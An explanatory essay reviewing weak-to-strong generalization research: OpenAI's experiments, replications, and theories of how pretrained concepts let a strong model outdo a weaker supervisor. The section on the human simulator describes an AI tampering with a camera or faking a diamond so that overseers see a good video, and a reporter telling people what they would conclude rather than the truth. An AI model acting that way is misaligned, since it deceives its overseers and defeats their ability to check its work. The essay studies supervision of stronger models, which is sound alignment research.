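# Does weak-to-strong generalization depend on concepts learned in pretraining?

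## What are weak-to-strong generalization and elicitation?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong AI model trains on a weaker model's answers, some of them wrong, and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and found it in nearly every setting they tried, though its size varied a great deal. They suggested that the strong model already has a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of its training, and that the weak model's answers need only bring that knowledge out. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. If this explanation is right, the effect might not occur in a system without pretraining, such as one that learned everything by trial and error.

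### The supervision problem

Developers shape today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The method depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when they can't. Suppose a future assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. Its users could not check whether the code does what they asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. They could still give ratings, but some would be wrong, and the assistant would train on those too.

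OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the research, describes people as "weak supervisors" of such systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) uses the same example, which had become less hypothetical by then, and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues studied an analogous problem with existing models. A small language model stands in for the human, and a large one stands in for the superhuman system. Researchers can measure success because they have the correct answers, which the large model never trains on. The analogy is imperfect because a small model may make mistakes in different places than a person would, and its mistakes may be harder or easier to copy.

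### Pretraining, representations and probes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that trains this model further on examples of a particular task, such as questions paired with answers.

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. If the numbers for true statements differ in some regular way from the numbers for false ones, the representation encodes the difference between true and false. Here, "concept" means only a distinction that a network's internal activity encodes, and saying that a model "knows" something means only that its internal activity encodes it.

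A linear probe tests whether a network represents a concept. The researcher freezes the network, collects its representations of many labelled inputs, and fits a simple classifier to them. The classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It can work out very little by itself, so if it separates true statements from false ones in examples it has not seen before, the network must already encode the distinction in an easily readable form. A concept that is easy to read or use in this way is called *salient*.

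In RLHF, people cannot rate every response a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then use its scores in place of human ratings.

### The experiment of 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. The models share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The experiment has three steps for each task.

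1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor. It then answers a fresh set of questions, and those answers, right and wrong alike, are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

For the language tasks, the team split each dataset in half. They trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other with probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. They then tested all three models on further questions with known answers.

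A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. The interest lies in how far it gets beyond that, and the standard measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student scored the same as its supervisor, 1 means it matched the ceiling, and a negative value means it did worse than its supervisor.

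PGR is a ratio, so it does not show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79.2% and a ceiling at 80% also give a PGR of 0.6. Burns and colleagues intuitively treat the ceiling as everything the strong model knows about the task, but fine-tuning on correct answers may also teach the model new things. If it does, a PGR below 1 does not prove that training on weak labels failed to draw out knowledge the model already had.

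### What Burns and colleagues found

The team turned each of the 22 language tasks, including ethics, common sense, sentiment and inference between sentences, into yes-or-no questions. Students almost always beat their supervisors. PGR exceeded 20% even when a very weak supervisor labelled data for a far larger student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of the supervisor and also with the size of the student, and the latter fits the idea that a larger model has more knowledge to elicit.

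Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. The pretraining data contained chess games, so the base models could already solve some puzzles. A few students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same base model had without fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this loss because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling, not with the base model.

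Results were worst for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses human raters preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. This is a concern because RLHF uses human raters' preferences to train a reward model.

Plain fine-tuning pushes the student to reproduce every weak label, errors included. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, a change to the quantity that training minimises. In effect it replaces each weak label with a blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

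$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

Here $w$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes", $\hat{s}$ is the student's rounded answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's answer, rising to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives 0.3 and the student's rounded answer is 1, the target at that weight is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards yes rather than no.

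With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point, about half the gap for GPT-4 under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier model. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. This is plausible, since blending in the student's own answers should help only where they are better than the supervisor's. The method also uses a little extra information, because it adjusts the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits datasets that the team had already balanced.

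### Later replications

Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model about one sixteenth its size. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets where the group could measure it. On four others, all the models were already almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, which EleutherAI considers only weak evidence that the loss helps at this scale.

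Better methods can recover much more of the gap, at least on small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares the results of human researchers and AI agents on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's model Claude then spent five days searching for better methods and reached 0.97. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. But the best method also worked on datasets that the agents had not used in their search, with a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding, according to Anthropic.

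The failures in this project bear more directly on elicitation, because in both cases the method got too little from the strong model to correct the weak supervisor's errors. The agents' second-best method worked on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues point out that it relies heavily on the strong model's answers before any fine-tuning, and that those answers were much poorer on code. They also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences between responses, as elicited, were too faint to correct the weak labels, and the researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have done more.

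### Teaching and elicitation

Fine-tuning can improve a model by teaching it a new ability or by eliciting one, which means getting the model to use an ability it already has. For example, asking someone to answer in French is elicitation and works only if they already speak the language, whereas a French course teaches it to them.

Burns and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor need only elicit what the strong model already knows. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also encode whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The weak labels then need only show the model that the task depends on this distinction, and labels with many errors could still do that. Burns and colleagues present the step from writing good code to recognising it as an intuition.

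Some of their experiments support it. On seven of the language tasks, they put five examples with correct answers into the prompt and left the network unchanged. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well this way as with fine-tuning. Five examples can hardly teach a model science or ethics, so the models must already have had most of the ability. They did worse when the examples had weak labels instead of correct answers.

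The team also fitted linear probes, again on a subset of the language tasks. A probe fitted to the frozen base model with correct answers averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers and 50% for guessing. The base model therefore encoded a good part of each task in readable form before any training on weak labels. When the team fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with correct answers, accuracy rose to 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the network, as one would expect if weak labels make an existing concept more salient. However, the probe still needed correct answers to find the distinction, and a human supervising a superhuman system would not have them.

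Other researchers have tried to separate elicitation from teaching by how much training has to change the model. *Bits That Count* measures the generalizable information that a model gains in training. When training elicits an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can be enough for the model to reach a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and finds that training 10 to 100 of them, chosen at random, can close up to half of the performance gap under study. A hundred parameters can store little of a new skill, so most of the skill must lie in the parts of the network that training didn't change.

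None of this settles why students outdo their supervisors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a mathematical model on the elicitation account. Yao, Wang and colleagues call pretraining the "essential prerequisite" in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), while *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any structural advantage over its supervisor.

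### Reinforcement learning, with and without pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning after pretraining, as in RLHF, begins with a network that has already learned to predict a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning from scratch begins with a network of random numbers and no human data. An example is a program that learns a board game by playing against itself, whose only feedback is a reward for each win.

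This difference matters on the elicitation account because weak labels can only bring out concepts the model already has. A pretrained model has many concepts before it receives any reward, and the open question is whether later training keeps them intact and easy to elicit. The board-game program has learned whatever distinctions helped it win, which may well include whether a piece is under threat. Nothing in its training would have led it to encode whether a statement is honest, so weak labels about honesty would have to teach it that concept from flawed examples, with no better version already in the network to compensate for the errors.

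Burns and colleagues were aware of the limit. In their plan for supervising superhuman systems, they assume that concepts such as honesty will come naturally to those systems. They warn that abilities learned through reinforcement learning may be harder to elicit than abilities shown in the pretraining data. They also warn that their results may look too good because human-written text already contained examples of strong performance. A small experiment with image models was meant to avoid this problem. They said they would revise the experiment if pretrained language models stopped being the dominant kind of system.

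A forum essay with the same title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), draws a stricter conclusion. If the student improves by settling on the closest match in its pretraining data, then that data must contain something close to the desired behaviour, and the best behaviour in it is roughly the limit of what weak labels can bring out. The essay allows one exception. A network's architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others, whatever the data, and these built-in tendencies might carry a student past its supervisor, and perhaps past human performance, in ways that have little to do with how humans think. An agent that learns from scratch would also have such tendencies, but it would have no human-written text to learn from.

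## How could pretrained concepts let a student correct its supervisor?

On the elicitation account, a student corrects its supervisor in three steps. First, pretraining determines which distinctions the student represents clearly, and therefore which rules for answering it can learn with only small changes. Second, the weak labels, despite their errors, fit one of these rules better than the others. Third, fine-tuning moves the student to that rule. If training is limited, it ends before the student has fitted the supervisor's errors that are hard or impossible for it to express.

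Several research groups have proved theorems that formalize parts of this account. The theorems differ mainly in what the student must already have, which ranges from a complete set of useful features to a rough idea of where to look for them.

### A worked example

For example, a model might grade essays by their substance, clarity and length. In this example, the three qualities vary independently, and the model measures each on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correct weights are 3 for substance, 1 for clarity and 0 for length, or (3, 1, 0). The supervisor undervalues substance and rewards long essays, so its weights are (2, 1, 2).

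On these scales, the mean squared difference between two sets of grades equals the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The supervisor's error is therefore (3 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² + (0 − 2)² = 5.

Suppose the student's representation encodes substance and clarity but not length. The student trains to match the supervisor's grades as closely as it can, which gives it the weights (2, 1, 0). Its error is 1, compared with the supervisor's 5, even though it never saw a correct grade. Its mean squared disagreement with the supervisor's grades is 4, the same as the reduction in error.

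The student keeps the wrong weight on substance because it can express a weight of 2 as easily as a weight of 3, and the labels give no evidence for 3.

### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the student's disagreement with the weak labels the *misfit*. They prove that under certain conditions the student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as the misfit:

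$$E(\text{student},\text{truth}) \le E(\text{supervisor},\text{truth}) - E(\text{student},\text{supervisor})$$

Here $E$ is the mean squared difference between two sets of answers. The result holds only for squared error, and the student must find the best possible fit to the weak labels. The set of rules the student can learn must contain the true rule. It must also be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two rules in it. The set is convex when training adjusts only the last layer of a network, because the student then chooses among weighted sums of fixed features.

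The proof is geometric, with each rule represented as a point. The student ends at the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. The set is convex and contains the truth, so it also contains the straight line from the student to the truth. If the angle between that line and the line from the student to the supervisor were less than 90°, a short step toward the truth would bring the student nearer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

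In the essay example, the angle is exactly 90°, so the gain equals the misfit. The gain can also exceed the misfit. If the student could not give substance a weight above 3.5 and the supervisor's weights were (4, 1, 2), the student would end at (3.5, 1, 0), with a misfit of 4.25 and a gain of 4.75.

The result depends mainly on the condition that the set contains the truth, so a student's disagreement with its supervisor is a good sign only if the student has the right concepts. For example, a student that encodes clarity and length but not substance learns (0, 1, 2) from the original labels. The misfit is still 4, but the student's error is 13, compared with the supervisor's 5.

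Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser bound for a student that can only approximate the true function and trains on a finite number of weak labels. If the student's best possible rule has a mean squared error of ε, the bound gains an error term of order √ε. Other error terms scale inversely with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making these terms ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

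In the synthetic experiments, the supervisor was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one. Both learned their representations from ten related tasks with 2,000 examples each. On 100 new tasks, the student's gain over its supervisor approximately equaled the misfit. The pattern also held when much smaller networks supervised MolBERT, a network pretrained on molecules, in predicting properties such as solubility.

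The molecular results also show the effect of the looser conditions. For one property, Charikar and colleagues list eight supervisors of different sizes. In every case, the student's error was between 0.04 and 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The exact theorem would rule this out. Supervisor error minus misfit was still useful for ranking the students, since the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error.

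Charikar and colleagues then cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one. When the eight-layer network trained on the two-layer network's labels, its disagreement with those labels measured how much accuracy it lost, as with the essay grader that lacked a concept of substance. They conclude that the quality of a network's representation, not its size, should decide which model counts as "strong".

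### Errors that the student could express

A large language model surely encodes how long an essay is, so it can express a supervisor's errors that depend on length. If students could drop only the errors they could not express, a strong model would have few errors to drop. The elicitation account therefore needs a weaker condition, that the truth is easier for the student to learn than the error, even when the student can express the error.

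Suppose the student's representation in the essay example encodes length, but five times more faintly than substance and clarity. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes weights in small steps that reduce the error. The faintness makes each step on length five times smaller and also reduces the step's effect on the grade fivefold, so the student learns to use length 25 times more slowly. When it has learned 95% of the weights on substance and clarity, it has learned about 11% of the weight on length. Its weights are then about (1.9, 0.95, 0.23) and its error is about 1.3. If it trains for 25 times as long, its weights reach about (2, 1, 1.9) and its error rises back to 4.6.

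Besides stopping early, training can be limited by adding a penalty on large weights. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student whose penalty is smaller in one direction, which represents a feature from pretraining. They find that the benefit of pretraining grows with ζ², where ζ is the correlation between this direction and the truth. When they gave the supervisor the best possible penalty of its own, students with a higher ζ beat it at some penalty strengths, but a student with a low ζ did not beat it at any strength. In this model, then, a concept that is only loosely related to the task is not enough to beat a well-trained supervisor.

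A student can sometimes correct its supervisor even when its training isn't limited. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a student that could imitate its supervisor perfectly and that fits every weak label in its training set. The supervisor learns from so few correct labels that its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student's error on new examples still approaches zero if it has enough weak labels, but it does no better than guessing if it has too few.

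The student can correct its supervisor because the direction that determines the right answer is more prominent in the student's features, though both models encode it. The student learns the rule with the smallest weights among those that fit its training labels. A small weight on a prominent direction has a large effect, so the student picks up the faint signal shared by the weak labels mainly through that direction. It fits the errors through a huge number of faint features, where they have little effect on new examples. In some cases, the same student fails when it trains on the supervisor's few correct labels, so a large number of very inaccurate labels can be more useful than a small number of good ones.

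### Correcting labels through their neighbours

The misfit theorem does not cover tasks with yes-or-no answers, which Burns and colleagues used for all their language experiments. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) covers such tasks and distinguishes two effects. The student can give the right answer on examples that the supervisor labelled wrongly (*pseudolabel correction*) and on examples that the supervisor did not label (*coverage expansion*).

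Both effects depend on which examples the student represents as similar. Suppose a simple rule labels film reviews as positive if they contain "great" and as negative if they contain "awful". It labels a sarcastic review ("Great, another sequel") as positive. Suppose also that the student represents this review much like nine correctly labelled complaints, and gives similar answers to similar inputs. It can then reproduce the wrong label only by getting the nine complaints wrong too, so it fits the labels better by classifying all ten as negative. It will also classify an unlabelled complaint as negative if it represents that complaint similarly.

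Lang and colleagues call the condition on the data *expansion*. Roughly, examples with a wrong label or no label must have many correctly labelled neighbours. This depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are, so the condition fails if the supervisor mislabels a whole neighbourhood. It can be checked on a finite dataset, and Lang and colleagues report evidence that it holds in practice.

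Pretraining affects which inputs the student treats as similar. A model that groups reviews by vocabulary would put the sarcastic review among the enthusiastic ones and keep the supervisor's error. But the theorem requires only a suitable arrangement of neighbours, and that arrangement need not come from pretraining.

### Choosing among latent concepts

The theories so far give the student useful features and let training combine them. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, start from a student that already has complete ways of answering. They model a pretrained language model as a mixture:

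$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

Each component $p_k$ is one way of answering a prompt $x$, such as formally or in the style of a teacher, and $\pi_k$ is the probability that the model uses it. The latent concept is the variable that picks the component. The behaviour the supervisor wants is one of the components, so the weak labels only need to identify which one.

A student can quickly learn from flawed examples which concept is intended, provided that the mistakes do not make a rival concept look more likely. If each of ten independent examples is twice as likely under the intended concept as under its closest rival, together they favour the intended concept by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1.

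Somerstep and colleagues prove that plain fine-tuning can fail to use this advantage. It trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's output, so the student learns the supervisor's errors in content along with the intended style. They instead propose *refinement*, in which the strong model sees weak examples in its prompt, infers what kind of answer they illustrate, and writes its own answers. These answers then replace the weak labels in fine-tuning.

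Wu and Sahai note that this contrasts with their own result, in which plain training on weak labels works. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. In Wu and Sahai's model, the errors end up in faint features that hardly affect answers to new questions. In the mixture model, the student can learn the flawed version of the intended style directly, and training on more weak labels only makes it copy that version more exactly.

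Somerstep and colleagues also propose a stricter test, in which the student must outperform the same strong model given no weak supervision. The chess students that solved fewer puzzles than their own base model would fail this test. On the elicitation account, the strong model already had the ability before it was trained on the weak labels, so that training could make it worse.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), by several of the same researchers, shows that within the mixture model both plain fine-tuning and refinement are biased, meaning they tend towards a somewhat wrong answer however much data they have. The proposed remedy is to estimate the components explicitly. The method uses the weak labels on the new task to estimate how often the supervisor uses each component, then produces answers from the strong model's better version of each component.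 It matches weak components to strong ones using data from an earlier task with both correct and weak labels, although it can also compare the components directly.

### A supervisor that teaches something

In the mixture model, the weak labels add no new ability. Moniri and Hassani also describe a student that must learn something new from its supervisor. Their example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires reasoning as well as vocabulary and grammar. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, so a student can acquire it in pretraining. Vocabulary and grammar are simpler, but the student can't learn them from other tasks.

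The mathematical version has one easy and one hard direction. A direction is easy if the correct answer tends to rise or fall along it, because a learner can detect this trend from any starting point. It is hard if the answer has no such trend. For example, if $z$ has a standard normal distribution, $z^3 - 3z$ has zero correlation with $z$, although $z$ determines it completely.

The supervisor starts with random weights and learns only the easy direction from one training step on correct labels. The student starts with some alignment to the hard direction. It learns the easy direction from one step on the weak labels and retains the hard one, so it ends up with both skills.

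This gain requires pretraining, but it is not pure elicitation, because the student learns the easy skill from the weak labels. The proof covers a single training step, and Moniri and Hassani warn that longer training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard skill. They also assume that the student starts with the hard skill. Two papers from May 2026 study how pretraining brings a hard concept within a student's reach.

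### Pretraining as a warm start

Yao and colleagues model the student as a single direction in a $d$-dimensional space. The correct answer depends only on how far an input lies along a target direction. Training gradually turns the student's direction, whose overlap with the target direction is 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

A student with a random start has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the target direction. For $d$ = 10,000 this is about 0.01, or an angle of 89.4°. Yao and colleagues consider only hard targets, whose direction can't be found from a linear or quadratic trend. For the simplest such target, the training signal toward the target direction is proportional to the square of the overlap. At an overlap of 0.01, the signal is about 10,000 times weaker than near the target, too weak to detect amid the random variation between examples. Adapting an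 earlier result, Yao and colleagues show that a student with a random start makes no progress even on correct labels when the number of examples is a fixed multiple of $d$.

This failure is therefore not specific to weak supervision, and it depends on the amount of data. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki cite a requirement of about $d^2$ examples for the simplest of these targets, which is 100 million for $d$ = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With that many correct labels, a student could find the direction from scratch.

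Pretraining gives the student a better starting point. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. They assume that this direction is close to the target. The method doesn't determine the direction's sign, so the weak labels are first used to choose between two opposite directions. This choice is a very pure form of elicitation because it takes only one bit of information.

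Further training improves the student only if it starts close enough to the target. Within a certain region around it, the training signal satisfies

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \ge \mu\,\lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi\,\lVert w - v_* \rVert$$

Here $w$ is the student's direction, $v_*$ is the target, and the left side measures how strongly training on weak labels pushes the student towards the target. On the right, μ is the strength of the pull towards the target, and φ bounds how much the supervisor's bias can misdirect the student. Far from the target, the first term is larger, so the student improves. At a distance of φ/μ, the two terms cancel, and the inequality no longer guarantees further progress.

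The supervisor's bias therefore limits how low the student's guaranteed error can go, and more labels do not lower that limit. In the theorem, the limit is a squared distance of 2φ²/μ² plus a term that depends on the size of the training steps. If φ/μ is 0.05, for example, the first term is 0.005, which corresponds to an angle of about 4°.

The proven region has a radius of only 0.6° to 6.1° for the three functions that Yao and colleagues worked out, but in simulation the region extended to about 50°. A simulated student with an initial overlap of 0.1 never beat its supervisor, whereas students that began at 0.7 or above soon did. With very long training, these students' error drifted back towards the supervisor's, as expected, because the student in this model can copy its supervisor exactly.

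The theorem limits the student's distance from the truth, so it proves that the student ends up closer than its supervisor only when the supervisor lies outside the region. Because the training signal is zero at the supervisor's own direction, the inequality above puts a supervisor inside the region within φ/μ of the truth. That is closer than the theorem guarantees for the student. The evidence for gains over these better supervisors comes from the simulations. Yao and colleagues also tested the warm-start idea on partly pretrained language models.

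### Finding a feature in a known subspace

Awano and Suzuki give the student less initial information. They give it a smaller space of $s$ dimensions that contains the target direction, but the student does not start near that direction. Similarly, a pretrained model might have a group of features related to politeness but no single feature for the kind of politeness a company wants from its assistant.

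The student writes its own inputs, nearly all of which lie in the smaller space, and the supervisor scores them. The training method transforms the scores to make the hidden direction easier to detect. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the direction from about $s^{1.5}$ scored examples, however large the full space is.

If $s$ = 100 and $d$ = 10,000, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs about 1,000 examples, while any method that draws its inputs from the whole space needs at least about 10,000. The student needs fewer examples as long as $s$ is smaller than $d^{2/3}$, about 464 here. Starting in the smaller space also raises the student's initial overlap with the target to about $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.1, ten times that of a random start in the full space.

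These 1,000 examples do not include the labels used to train the supervisor, which must already be closely aligned with the target direction. For a target like the one in Awano and Suzuki's experiment, training the supervisor takes about $d^2 s$ correct labels, or 10 billion at these sizes. In this theory, pretraining narrows the student's search for the target direction, and the supervisor supplies the direction itself.

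The guarantee is also limited by the supervisor's accuracy, because the student's alignment error cannot fall below the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the supervisor in another sense, because it learns the target task while keeping other skills that the specialised supervisor never had. That would matter a great deal for a general assistant, but Burns and colleagues measured a different effect, in which the student beat the supervisor on the supervisor's own task. The theorem explains how weak labels can elicit a feature efficiently, but not why the student should then use the feature better than its supervisor does.

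In a simulation with $d$ = 1,024 and $s$ = 128, the student kept an existing skill while learning a new one. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the parts of the student learning the target task had an overlap of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the parts responsible for a second, related task still had an overlap of about 1 with that task's direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels had not finished learning the target after 20 million steps, and by then the parts responsible for the second task had shifted towards the target. Ordinary fine-tuning also differed in drawing its inputs from the whole space and omitting the transformation, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

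Burns and colleagues got better students by first training the strong model on unlabelled text related to the task. Awano and Suzuki interpret this finding using their theory, in which the extra training would concentrate the student's inputs in the relevant space and so allow a more accurate alignment.

### What the theories take for granted

Nearly all these theories assume that the student already has most of what it needs. Charikar and colleagues assume that it can represent the true function, Somerstep and colleagues that the desired behaviour is one of its components, and Yao and colleagues that the main direction in the pretraining data is close to the target. The theorems show that flawed labels can be enough for such a student, but not that the models Burns and colleagues tested were such students or that every gain arose this way.

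Most of them also don't require the useful features to come from pretraining. In one of their synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues did no pretraining. They made the student's representation by adding a little noise to the true one, and the supervisor's by adding five times as much. The gain again matched the misfit. The same theorem would apply to a student that got equally good features from its architecture or from another kind of training.

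A gain that grows with the student's disagreement with its supervisor is therefore weak evidence for elicitation. Burns and colleagues observed this pattern and the misfit theorem predicts it, but the theorem also applies to a student with no pretrained concepts, if the set of rules the student can learn is convex and contains the true one. Moniri and Hassani also describe a gain without pretrained concepts. Their supervisor's training penalizes large weights too little, and the student does better because its own training adds a further penalty that compensates.

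The theories also make no single prediction about larger students. A richer representation is more likely to contain the truth, but it may also make the supervisor's errors easier to express. Burns and colleagues found that recovery rose with student size on language tasks and fell on chess puzzles, and the theories can be fitted to either trend after the fact. A sharper test would keep the architecture and the weak labels fixed and vary only the amount of pretraining.

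## When does the student copy its supervisor's mistakes instead?

Weak labels fit at least two concepts, the right answer and what this supervisor would say. The second fits better because it also accounts for the wrong labels, but a student that learned it perfectly would have a PGR of 0. On the elicitation account, students avoid learning it because pretraining has made the right answer easier for them to use. But pretraining on human text may also teach a model what people tend to say, including their common mistakes, and then the labels favour copying the supervisor.

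EleutherAI describes the conflict in Bayesian terms. The student gives the truth a higher prior probability, but the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's way of answering. Suppose the supervisor gets one label in ten wrong. The hypothesis "these are the right answers" then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.1. If the supervisor is very predictable, the hypothesis "these are the supervisor's answers" might give every label 0.99. Ten labels with one error would favour the second hypothesis by 1.1⁹ × 9.9, or about 23 to 1. A student that began with odds of a million to one on the right answers would lose that advantage after about 44 labels.

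Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and few supervisors are that predictable. But the example shows why the pattern of errors matters. If the errors were random, no hypothesis could predict them, and the student's initial bias toward the truth would remain.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem two years before the OpenAI experiments. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

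To predict that video correctly, the network must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases they can answer confidently themselves, hoping it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* takes the network's representation of the room and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so correct labels can't distinguish them. They differ when the tampering is invisible on camera, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. If the training labels contain any human mistakes, the simulator fits them better.

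Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail. This argument shows that a network could end up as a simulator, but they do not claim that real networks usually do.

Training only on easy questions also has a drawback. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles that people find easy. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the base model or slightly worse. The training solutions contained no mistakes to copy, so correct labels on easy cases do not by themselves bring out the ability to solve hard ones.

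Burns and colleagues list *imitation saliency* as one of their main limitations. They expect future models to have salient representations of human behaviour. Their own students, however, may have had no features for predicting what a small language model would answer, so copying may have been harder for them than it will be for a superhuman model with human supervisors. To explore this, they varied how easy the supervisor's errors were to predict.

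### Equal accuracy, different errors

The simplest of these experiments used science questions and linear probes on a frozen model. Each supervisor was a probe with access to only some of the model's features, while the student had access to all of them, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor's accuracy, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

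Burns and colleagues then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels, because random errors tend to average out. In a third version, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the original supervisor, so it removed the random errors but kept the patterned ones. The student's features were the same in all three versions, so the quality of a pretrained representation does not by itself determine how much a student gains.

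The team also tried several error patterns on ordinary language tasks, each with as many errors as a real weak model would make. One set of labels was wrong on the longest questions, and another was wrong on the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned to copy the errors on long questions much faster than they learned to copy a real supervisor's errors, presumably because length is easy to detect.

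Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for students whose answers depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear layer on top of frozen features. Like the essay grader with no concept of length, such a student drops the errors it cannot represent, so equally accurate supervisors can produce students with very different accuracy. One of their examples compares two cases in which the supervisors have the same mean squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

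They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is always enough to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. In their example, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent, and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor outputs $2u + z + v$. The student cannot represent $v$, so it learns $2u + z$.

| If the truth is | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
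| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

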